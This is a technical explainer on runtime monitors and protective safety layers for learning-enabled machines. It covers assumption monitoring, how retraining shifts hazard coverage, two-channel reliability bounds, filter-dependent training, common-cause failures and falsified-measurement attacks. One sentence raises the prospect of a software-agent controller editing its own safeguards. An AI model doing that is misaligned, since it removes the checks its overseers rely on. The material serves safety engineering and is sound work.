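Their own monitor bets on particular outcomes and can use details such as the robot's position. It also accepts models that give a range for each probability, here 0.65 to 0.85. When the robot heads right, one possible bet multiplies the evidence by 1.1 if it moves right and by 0.4 if it slips. Under the model, this bet can't increase the evidence on average, because the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the evidence would reach 20 after about 67 steps if the robot always headed right.

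The right bet isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to learn it. In a version where the robot headed left 90% of the time, a monitor that used position needed about 350 steps, one that used prediction scores needed about 1,200, and one that learned each transition separately needed about 2,100. The last was slow because it had to learn the effect of the same wind separately in each cell.

Kurečka and colleagues also ran 925 test cases. False alarms stayed below the permitted 5% in every case where the model was right. When the model was wrong, their general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs, the score-based one 15.8% and the transition-by-transition one 21.5%. These figures exclude runs in which even a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised no alarm, so the monitors missed a higher proportion of mismatches overall.

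### A list of design assumptions

Many layers have no single function or model to test, but their designers can still list what they assumed. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues do this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. They assume, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled, that its sonar measures distances to within a set error, and that the obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports obstacles that aren't there.

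A monitor raises fewer pointless alarms if it ignores assumptions that are irrelevant at the moment. The assumption that the detector misses no obstacles is irrelevant when it has reported one, and the assumption that it reports no false obstacles is irrelevant when it has reported nothing. However, the paper's formula swaps these two assumptions, which contradicts the paper's explanation. A monitor built from that formula would ignore missed obstacles exactly when they matter, and no test of its hardware would reveal the mistake.

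The vehicle can't observe its true distance from an obstacle, so each monitor outputs a confidence along with its verdict. The simplest way to combine confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 for the vehicle's response and 0.8 for the sonar give 0.72. This is correct only if the assumptions fail independently, but murky water can violate several sonar assumptions at once.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* on a simulated car that has to get up a hill and on an underwater vehicle, each with two monitored assumptions. They measured how well the confidence separated safe outcomes from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the car, the single monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82,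 barely better than the best single monitor's 0.80. The combined confidence was also too high in places, exceeding the actual share of safe outcomes by up to about 18 percentage points in both studies.

Some assumptions take months of operation to check. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a component's operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy, windy night, and keeps separate evidence for each. The remaining uncertainty about a yes-or-no guarantee is typically 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations. An object detector would have an uncertainty of 0.001 for clear days after 1,998 observations and 0.2 for rainy nights after 8, a difference that a single figure for all 2,006 observations would hide.

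### What silence means

Each kind of monitor has its own blind spot:

| What the monitor tests | What it has to observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate | The full state at every step | Violations in states that the machine never visits |
| A model of the surroundings | Each state, each action and the model's prediction | Errors that cancel out in the quantity it measures |
| Listed design assumptions | Commands, the machine's response and sensor readings | Assumptions that nobody listed |
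| Performance in each situation | The conditions and, later, whether the component was right | Problems in rare situations |

All of them also depend on truthful measurements, which a fault or an attacker can falsify.

The false-alarm bound covers none of these blind spots. It limits how often the monitor raises an alarm when the assumption holds, and a monitor that never raised one would meet it perfectly. To bound missed detections, engineers also have to assume something about the violation. Giacobbe and colleagues derive such a bound for a violation that lasts. Each step gets a score, which is the unexpected rise in the certificate divided by a bound on how far it could fall. Suppose the average score is at least *ε* at every step, and the monitor puts all its starting capital on a stake of *ε*/2. It then raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − *γ* within

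*n* = (8/*ε*²) ln(1/(*αγ*))

observations, provided that no single score exceeds 1. With *α* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.1, a violation of 0.1 takes at most about 4,200 observations and one of 0.05 about 17,000. Actual delays can be much shorter, but halving the violation quadruples the bound. Nobody knows *ε* in advance either, so the formula is more useful for judging which violations a monitor could catch than for guaranteeing that it will.

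A short run may end before detection is possible. Cao and colleagues tested a second oscillator whose neural certificate was invalid from the start. The evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, so runs of 100 steps raised no alarms. With the patient threshold, 47% of a million 400-step runs raised an alarm.

Suppose one machine in ten is running under a broken assumption, and its monitor detects 38% of such cases, as happened with the linear controller that was 5% too weak. Suppose also that 5% of sound machines give a false alarm. If the monitor stays silent, the chance of a broken assumption falls only from 10% to 7%. If it raises an alarm, the chance rises to 46%, well below the 95% that a reader might infer from *α* = 0.05. False alarms are often rarer than the bound allows, which makes an alarm stronger evidence of a broken assumption.

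The bound also applies to one run at a time if the monitor restarts for each run. A delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day at *α* = 0.05 could average five false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, its engineers would have to set the threshold at 2,000, and evidence growing by 10% a step would then take 80 steps to reach it instead of 32. Ruchkin and colleagues count false alarms as safe and only missed alarms as unsafe. That holds for a single decision, but people who see too many false alarms stop responding to alarms or switch the protection off.

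Proof tests, such as a hard stop on a test track, can reach some of the states that normal operation avoids. Technicians can test the monitor itself by deliberately weakening the brake commands and checking that the alarm goes off, much as the researchers did with the robot arm. In that experiment, the monitored stop prevented 64 of the arm's 83 exits (77%), but the figure might be very different for other faults.

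### When the layer itself is in doubt

When this kind of monitor raises an alarm, the usual response to danger, letting the protective layer take over, may not be safe. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a certificate typically supplies both the test for when to intervene and the information needed to calculate the safe command. If the certificate is wrong, the backup may be wrong as well. For example, the vehicle's backup controller relies on the same 6 m/s² figure as the rule that triggers it.

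The best fallback doesn't rely on the assumption in doubt. The robot arm and the heated vessel can both reach a safe state without a model. The arm's joint brakes lock it in place whatever its barrier function outputs, and the vessel can switch off its heater.

A moving vehicle has no such state available, but it can widen its margins. Its layer was designed to act 41 m from an obstacle. If the vehicle limits its speed to 12 m/s after an alarm, it can stop within that distance even if its brakes slow it at only 2 m/s², a third of the assumed value. This makes every journey longer until someone checks the brakes. A shield could similarly switch to an older, more cautious model. Henzinger and colleagues describe a version of their monitor that compares two models on the same observations. In their tests, it could often identify the better predictor after a few hundred steps.

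Switching off a layer whose assumptions are in doubt is seldom the right response, though it depends on what the layer does. With worn brakes, the vehicle's layer still cuts the collision speed from 20 m/s to about 11.5 m/s, so keeping it on is much better than having no layer. A layer that steers is more dangerous when it is wrong. The filter that Sahin and colleagues tested sometimes took a simulated car off the track because it assumed the wrong grip. Engineers need separate protection against a steering layer's errors, such as the trips and the safety pilot in the proposed flight test of a neural network.

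Knowing which assumption has failed also helps. An alarm from a certificate shows only that *B* is rising too much, which could be caused by a worn actuator, a new load or a change in the controller. Separate monitors for listed assumptions can indicate whether the problem is in the sonar or in the vehicle's response, which call for different reactions. Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how to choose the reaction.

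*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify in advance, for each assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response, its deadline and who has authority to resolve the event. Protection on the machine itself should keep working when a central monitoring service fails.

The deadline is often the hardest requirement to meet. If the vehicle's monitor runs every tenth of a second, needs 32 steps to raise an alarm, and starts collecting evidence only when the lorry appears, then at 20 m/s the vehicle travels 64 m before the alarm. That is more than the 58 m it needs to stop with worn brakes. The monitor therefore has to detect the wear during earlier, ordinary stops, and those have to be hard enough to distinguish worn brakes from good ones.

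## How retraining changes what the layer catches

Retraining can make a protective layer less useful by changing the kinds of danger that the controller creates, even if all the layer's parts work and its model of the machine stays accurate.

### Multiplying two measurements

The usual safety argument treats the controller and the layer separately. Engineers measure how often the controller creates a dangerous situation and what share of those situations the layer averts, then calculate

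accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − hazard coverage)

Suppose a car's controller creates one dangerous situation every 1,000 km and the layer averts 99% of them. The car should then crash once every 100,000 km. To demonstrate that rate directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 km of driving without a crash. They could make a rough estimate of the hazard rate in perhaps a tenth of that distance and use simulated emergencies to measure the share of dangerous situations the layer averts. It seems that after retraining they would need to measure only the hazard rate again.

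Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory. The equation is correct for any single version of the controller. The mistake is to reuse the coverage measured with one version for the next, because coverage is an average over the hazards that the controller creates:

hazard coverage = Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of hazards that are of type *i*, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of that type that the layer averts. Training can change every *q*<sub>*i*</sub> without changing any *c*<sub>*i*</sub>.

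The heated vessel's trip averts overheating but can't stop a runaway reaction. Suppose a retrained controller heats more gently and makes up the lost time by adding the ingredient faster. Over 10,000 batches, the results might be:

| | Old controller | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 80 | 10 |
| Runaway reactions | 20 | 25 |
| Bursts without the trip | 100 | 35 |
| Hazard coverage | 80% | 29% |
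| Bursts with the trip | 20 | 25 |

The retrained controller is 65% safer on its own, but the protected vessel bursts 25% more often. An engineer who reused the layer's old coverage would have predicted 7 bursts instead of 25.

Lower coverage does not by itself cause more accidents. If runaway reactions had stayed at 20, coverage would still have dropped to 33%, but the number of bursts would not have changed. Accidents become more frequent only if the controller creates more of the hazards that the layer misses, or harder versions of those it usually catches.

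### A car at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved a copy at five stages of training. The protective layer, which had no learned parts, stayed the same throughout. It located obstacles with a simulated lidar, or laser scanner, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop comfortably.

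Each copy drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers first ran each scenario without the layer, until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same commands with the layer on, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and this would have counted as a success.

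Averaging the published figures over the four traffic levels gives:

| Stage of training | Crashes per km without the layer | Hazard coverage | Crashes per km with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The layer made every version of the controller safer. The stage 5 controller was the safest on its own, but with the layer, the car was safest using the stage 2 controller. In the worst case, with twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 controller alone crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller alone. With the layer, the car crashed 18% more often using the stage 5 controller than using the stage 2 controller, because coverage had fallen from 75% at stage 2 to 60% at stage 5.

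Someone who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km at stage 5, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

False alarms changed too. In the two settings with extra vehicles, the layer's false-alarm rate doubled between the first and last stages.

Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their car crashed every kilometre or two, which made crashes easy to count, but a roadworthy car would crash far less often. The replay method also left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause, and the analysis weighted bumping a fence the same as hitting pedestrians.

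With 600 trips at each traffic level, the fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance. The increase in crashes is less certain, because a rough calculation gives the 18% figure a margin of error of at least 20 percentage points. However, crashes did increase at all four traffic levels.

There seems to be no published replication, either with this car or with a better-trained one. Other work suggests another way a layer's performance can depend on the controller. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses safety filters that learn to estimate danger from the cautious behaviour of a safety controller. Their estimates are poor when they are used with a controller that visits different states and tries different actions. Retraining could then reduce *c*<sub>*i*</sub> as well as change *q*<sub>*i*</sub>.

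### A bound that doesn't depend on the mix of hazards

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, replace hazard coverage with the probability that the layer's design is imperfect. The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its required failure probability was 10<sup>-3</sup> per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

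Engineers can't normally multiply the failure probabilities of two such systems to get the chance that both fail. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, the chance that both fail on the same demand is usually more than one in a million, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different kind of probability for the simple system. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that its design contains a fault that would make it fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps:

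1. If the simple system is perfect, it handles every demand. Both systems can therefore fail together only if the simple one is imperfect and the complex one fails.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple system, namely that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. The simple system's design was either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. For given values of *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, a failure of the complex system on this demand therefore tells us nothing about whether the simple one is perfect.

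The probability that both fail is then at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. With *p*<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>-3</sup> and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>-2</sup>, it is at most 10<sup>-5</sup> per demand. The bound holds even if the failures are correlated, because the second step already assumes complete correlation.

Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for a complex system that runs continuously under a simple "monitor", here called a protective layer. The rate of dangerous failures is at most the complex system's own failure rate multiplied by *p*<sub>B</sub>. Retraining a controller changes its failure rate but not *p*<sub>B</sub>, so engineers would only have to measure the controller again, as in the usual argument.

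The drawback is that a layer counts as perfect only if it averts every dangerous situation. The braking layer in the car experiment missed about a quarter or more of crashes, so it was certainly imperfect and *p*<sub>B</sub> was 1. The bound is still correct, but it equals the crash rate of the controller alone and so doesn't reflect the crashes the layer prevented. For the stage 5 controller with extra vehicles, the bound is 0.51 crashes per km, while the protected car had 0.204.

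A narrower claim can be more useful. For example, engineers might claim that the heated vessel's trip is perfectly designed for plain overheating but does nothing about runaway reactions. They could then multiply the overheating rate by *p*<sub>B</sub> and add the full rate of runaway reactions. They would have to measure both rates again after retraining, but a change in the mix of the two could no longer mislead them.

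### Estimating imperfection

Evidence for a small *p*<sub>B</sub> comes from a simple design, a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 10<sup>-2</sup> and 10<sup>-4</sup> credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. One design failure refutes a claim of perfection, and a retrained controller that takes the machine into new situations could expose a fault that had always been there.

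This reasoning favours layers without learned parts. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues judge in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that a perfect learned model is unlikely to exist for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* to a simple system that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning it can fail, but extremely rarely.

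Neither probability is known exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the complex system fails a test, assessors may wonder whether the designers of both systems misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes common to both systems:

probability of failure ≤ *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

With *C* = 10<sup>-5</sup>, the example's total is about 2×10<sup>-5</sup>. This value of *C* was the recommended limit for such claims in British nuclear plants. Cutting the probability of imperfection tenfold, to 10<sup>-3</sup>, would reduce the total only to 1.1×10<sup>-5</sup>.

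In a related result, Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid assuming independent beliefs by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>-4</sup> and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>-4</sup> can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10<sup>-8</sup>.

### What breaks the bound

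A layer can meet its specification and still fail because the specification is wrong. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank while they were trying to recover.

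Littlewood and Rushby point out that a specification may fit reality on one demand and not on another, but the third step of their argument requires its accuracy to be fixed. A braking layer that assumes 6 m/s² of deceleration may handle every emergency on a dry road and fail on ice. If a retrained controller drives faster on ice, the same wrong assumption causes more accidents, and the bound no longer separates the layer from the controller.

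The basic bound covers only design mistakes, so it also excludes hidden hardware failures. For example, even a perfectly designed trip does nothing when its sensor pipe is plugged. If hardware failures are independent of the controller's errors, engineers can add the layer's probability of failure on demand to *p*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the vessel's controller creates danger in one batch out of 1,000, *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, and the trip's probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, as calculated earlier. Leaving aside common causes, the chance of a burst is at most 10<sup>-3</sup> × (0.01 + 0.0088), or about 1.9×10<sup>-5</sup> per batch. An integrity monitor, which lowers the trip's figure to 0.00099, reduces this bound to about 1.1×10<sup>-5</sup>. If nobody tested the trip for decades, its probability of hardware failure would grow until it made up most of the sum, however good the design.

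### Training with the layer switched on

Controllers that learn by trial and error make many dangerous mistakes, so engineers often train them with the protective layer running. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers for a simulated drone this way. The drone broke its limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 83% for a controller trained without the layer or any penalty for violations.

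The disadvantage is that the layer corrects a dangerous command before anything bad happens, so the controller may never learn that the command was dangerous. To counter this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the controller's reward whenever the filter corrected it, in proportion to the squared size of the correction. They then scored how closely each drone followed a figure-eight path, with a maximum of 250:

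| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With the filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the controller depended almost completely on the filter. With a larger penalty, it no longer needed the filter to follow the path. Every version still broke the drone's safety limits when it flew without the filter, although higher penalties reduced the number of violations.

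Penalties helped less in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trained controllers to play a two-player version of the video game Snake. The shield blocked moves that were likely to end in a collision. In tests without the shield, a controller trained without it won 870 of 1,000 games, while one trained with it won 698. Penalising blocked moves during training raised the latter figure to only 741 or 776, depending on how strict the training shield was. With the shield on, every controller won between 906 and 925 games, so a test of the complete system would hardly have shown the difference.

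Other experiments suggest that a controller's reliance on its shield need not last. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained controllers in six small simulated worlds and counted safety violations after learning. Controllers that never had a shield averaged 1,023 violations. Removing the shield suddenly partway through training led to 502, and phasing it out gradually led to 5. The gradual method exposes the controller to some consequences of its mistakes while the shield still prevents most of them.

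Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation using both a filter and a safety reward. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. A controller can therefore learn much of what a filter would enforce, but a few successful demonstrations aren't enough to establish that it no longer needs one.

Training with the layer that will be present in service also has advantages. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a filter to a stable controller can make the machine circle endlessly or settle in the wrong place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs each controller with the same filter in training and in use, so that the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*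 (2025) proves that training under a filter need not reduce final performance if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the controller no more than necessary.

A controller's reliance on the protective layer does little harm while the layer works. But if the layer has a hidden failure, a controller that depends on it will soon cause an accident, because it may place a demand on the layer on nearly every journey. That is too often for proof tests to find the failure first, so such a controller needs a fast integrity monitor on the layer.

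Penalising interventions could also push the controller towards hazards that the layer misses, because the penalty only teaches it to avoid those the layer detects. On the heated vessel, the penalty would discourage overheating but not fast addition of the ingredient, so the controller might replace the first hazard with the second. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the layer's alerts in training would further reduce the layer's coverage, and leave the question to future experiments.

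### Testing after every update

A calendar test can't detect any of these changes. Technicians who test the trip the day after an update will find that it still opens the contactor at the right pressure. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the controller and the layer together whenever the learned part changes. Bensalem and colleagues similarly call for testing the whole system as well as analyzing its learned components.

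A joint test can reuse the method of the car experiment. Engineers run the new controller through a fixed set of scenarios in simulation, first without the layer and then with it. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes an earlier driving study that compared the same scenarios with and without a monitor in this way, to count both the failures it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for such comparisons:

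- *Safety gain* is the benefit that the layer brings.
- *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains with the layer in place.
- *Availability cost* is the performance lost to its interventions.

Engineers should decide whether to deploy the update by comparing its residual hazard with that of the previous controller and layer together. By that standard, the stage 5 controller in the car experiment would not have replaced the stage 2 controller, although it would have passed a comparison of the controllers alone.

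The joint test should also record how often the layer has to act, because more frequent demands may make the old test interval too long. A few simulated runs with a fault in the layer would show how quickly the new controller reaches an unsafe state, and therefore how fast the integrity monitor has to respond.

Measuring the layer's coverage for a mature controller takes a lot of simulated driving. If the controller creates one hazard every 1,000 km, collecting 300 hazards takes about 300,000 km. If the layer averts all 300, engineers can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 99%. Directly demonstrating a rate of at most one crash per 100,000 km would take the same distance, so the saving expected from the usual argument disappears. Starting the simulations in difficult situations produces hazards faster, but engineers then have to show that the mix of hazards matches what the new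 controller would create in service.

The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs a joint test. In the car experiment, coverage barely changed between stages 1 and 2, even though the controller's crash rate fell by more than a third. Between stages 2 and 3, the controller got worse and coverage fell.

Joint tests don't replace calendar tests, because a simulation of one software version can't detect a plugged pipe or welded contact on a particular machine. An update should therefore trigger a joint test without changing when the next proof test is due. If the update also changes the signals that the integrity monitor uses, technicians need to repeat the monitor's fault-injection tests before the machine returns to service.

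## Shared causes and tampering

The common-cause factor *β* accounts for single events that disable both the heated vessel's trip and its monitor, without specifying what causes them. To reduce *β*, designers have to find out what the two devices share.

### What independence means in practice

Two devices are independent with respect to an event if that event can't disable both. For example, a trip and a monitor with separate sensor pipes are independent with respect to a plugged pipe, but not with respect to a fire in a cabinet that houses both their logic units.

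| Shared item | How one event defeats both the layer and its monitor | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Both pressure sensors are on one pipe. Sludge plugs it, and both read the same trapped pressure, so comparing them reveals nothing. | A separate connection to the vessel for each sensor |
| Power | One battery feeds a circuit breaker's trip coil and its alarm. When the battery goes flat, the breaker can't trip and the alarm can't sound. | A separate supply for the alarm |
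| Processors | The processor's clock runs at half speed. The braking layer acts late, and the monitor times it by the same clock and measures no delay. | A separate chip with its own clock |
| Software | Both programs use the same routine to convert the sensor signal into bar. An error in it halves both readings. | A monitor that measures something else, such as the heater's current |
| Configuration rights | One engineer can edit the trip's limit and the monitor's copy of it, and types 100 bar instead of 10 into both. | Separate accounts and a second person's approval |
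| Maintenance staff | One technician closes the valves to both sensors for a test and forgets to reopen them. | Different people, or tests on different days |

Configuration rights need particular care when the controller is a software agent that could edit its own safeguards.

Some shared dependencies are hard to notice on a wiring diagram. *Physical AI* warns that a failure in shared scheduling, memory, power or state estimation can disable both a learned controller and its safeguards. Designers can reserve part of the memory's bandwidth for the safeguards or run them on separate controllers. Reserved bandwidth prevents a busy neural network from slowing the safeguards, but both still stop if their shared processor fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends stating independence assumptions and testing what happens when a handover fails or information degrades. On a real machine,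 engineers can disconnect one power supply or network at a time and record everything that stops working.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the percentage of critical hazards that have a barrier able to act without relying on the learned controller. The heated vessel scores 50% if its two critical hazards are overheating and a runaway reaction, because the trip averts only the first. The measure doesn't account for anything a layer shares with its monitor.

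### Frozen sensors on an Airbus

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France for system checks at the end of a lease. Its stall protection relied on sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, a synopsis by the French air-accident investigators, two of these sensors stuck at about 32,000 feet and stayed that way for the rest of the flight.

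The cause was a single maintenance job. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that staff rinsed the aircraft without shielding the sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and later froze. The pilot-training site Code7700 reports that the two sensors stuck at almost identical values. A monitor that uses majority voting would accept two such sensors and reject a third that disagreed, even if only the third still worked.

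The crew didn't know about the ice when they began a low-speed check of the stall protection. FlightGlobal reports that they should have done the check at 14,000 feet but started it below 4,100. The blocked sensors made the protection's limit speeds too low, and the crew lost control while waiting for the protection to act. All seven people on board died. The check exposed the aircraft to the danger the protection was meant to prevent. The proof test on the heated vessel avoids this by using a hand pump, so nobody is harmed if the trip is broken.

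### Separate programs with the same mistake

Separately written programs can also fail together. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs, produced by five agent systems in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

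Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle passing through all three points. This can be larger than the smallest circle containing the points, which they should have used. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, because voting removes mistakes that only one program makes. If two programs share a mistake, they outvote the correct one. A monitor that repeats the layer's calculation in a new program can therefore make the same mistakes as the layer, so it is better for the monitor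 to measure a different quantity.

### Correct programs with the same false input

A protective layer with no faults of its own can still approve a dangerous action if it uses the same false information as the controller. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local electricity grid with 26 solar plants. A controller sent requests to feed in more solar power, and a protective layer called a gate calculated whether the voltage would stay within its limits. Both relied on the plants' reports. A gate that also used standard checks for bad data approved 3% of unsafe requests when the reports were true, but 95% when they were falsified in a way designed to pass those checks.

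Requesting the same reports again hardly helped, and the gate still approved 94% of unsafe requests. Adding a 0.5% safety margin reduced this to 71%, but the gate then rejected half of the safe requests. A better gate read four customers' electricity meters, which the false reports could not affect, and tested part of each change before approving the rest. It approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests and rejected 22% of safe ones. The 22% would be lower in ordinary operation because every request in the test was close to the limit.

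The gate's performance also depended on how it used the meters. Xia compared two methods at similar rates of false rejection. When the gate used the four readings as only one input to its overall estimate of the grid, the false reports largely outweighed them, and the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests. When the readings could override the estimate, it approved 8%.

The meters were independent of the solar plants' reports, but not of the operator's records, which list which of the grid's three phases (separate live conductors) each plant and meter is on. When the records listed a solar plant on the wrong phase, the original gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved one 12%. Xia concludes that independence depends on the threat. Querying the plants again is nearly as informative as reading the meters if the records are wrong but nobody has tampered with the plants' reports, and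 worthless if someone controls those reports.

### The case for limited sharing

A layer that is completely separate from the learned controller can't use any of its information, so it may intervene when there is no danger. *Synergistic Simplex*, the design that uses lane information to avoid unnecessary emergency stops, lets the layer and the learned part exchange information under rules meant to preserve the safety guarantee.

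From the layer to the learned part, the exchange works as follows:

1. The learned part proposes an action, and the layer checks it.
2. If the action breaks a safety limit, the layer sends back the relevant constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests another proposal.
3. The layer checks the new proposal too.
4. If that also fails, the layer brakes the car.

Every action has therefore either passed the layer's check or come from the layer itself. A useless second proposal only adds a delay, which the layer must allow for in its stopping distance.

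Information going the other way is riskier because the layer can't verify it. The paper maps which software functions depend on which others. The layer guards against errors in the learned obstacle detector, so it may use a function's output only if no chain of dependence connects that function to the detector. It may use lane detection, but not an image-processing step that feeds the detector, because an error in that step could affect both the detector and the layer. The paper also excludes functions that depend on the detector, such as the planner, because using them would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

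In one simulated test, the learned detector missed an obstacle in the next lane. The previous design, which did not exchange lane information, completed one of ten runs, and the version that did completed seven. Neither version collided with anything. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned controller alone crashed in all ten runs, while both protected versions stopped every time. In another simulation, which tested the requests for new proposals, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. The researchers haven't tested both directions of the exchange together in one car.

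The guarantee covers only failures of the obstacle detector, and it assumes that the sensors work, obstacles are stationary and lane detection is correct. In the first simulation, the obstacle and lane outputs came from the same neural network and sensors, so fog or a bad update could make both wrong at once.

In that case, sharing lane information makes the car less safe than the previous design. Suppose that:

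- a lane error alone causes a crash with probability 0.1
- a missed obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9 if the layer doesn't act
- a lane error makes the layer ignore the obstacle half the time.

If both detectors fail, the paper's formulas give a crash probability of 10% for the previous design, just over 50% with shared lane information, and 91% with no protective layer. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but whether it is depends on how often lane errors mislead the layer, which the paper did not measure.

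The paper also argues that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. However, engineers can test brakes regularly and estimate their failure rate, and doing the same for a learned lane detector is much harder. Sharing is easier to justify when it can only make the layer more cautious. If the learned detector reports an obstacle that the layer has missed, braking for it will usually do little harm even if the report is false. Lane information, by contrast, can lead the layer not to brake.

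### Random and deliberate errors

Most of these shared failures can happen by accident, but people have also deliberately attacked industrial safety controllers.

If each of three pressure sensors independently gives a false reading at random 0.1% of the time, at least two are wrong together about three times in a million. Engineers can use that figure in a reliability calculation and add a common-cause factor. Neither the individual error rate nor the common-cause factor applies to tampering, because an attacker who can alter two sensors may alter both at the worst possible moment.

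A rate measured against one attack may also be useless for predicting the rate against another. Xia's improved gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests in the first tests, but 87% when the attack was tailored to it. One of the gate's inputs still came from the suspect reports. After Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, the approval rate fell to 20% across the range of attacks simulated.

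Engineers therefore need to consider how many measurements an attacker could alter, as well as how often those measurements fail by chance.

### How many false measurements a layer can tolerate

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a design condition for tampering. When an attacker can falsify up to *q* of the measurements a layer reads, the layer can keep the machine safe without interrupting it unnecessarily only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after removing any 2*q* of those measurements.

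For example, suppose several sensors measure the heated vessel's pressure, and the trip should act at 10 bar. Ignoring ordinary measurement error, the readings allow these conclusions:

| Sensors | Most that can be false (*q*) | Readings in bar | Possible true pressure |
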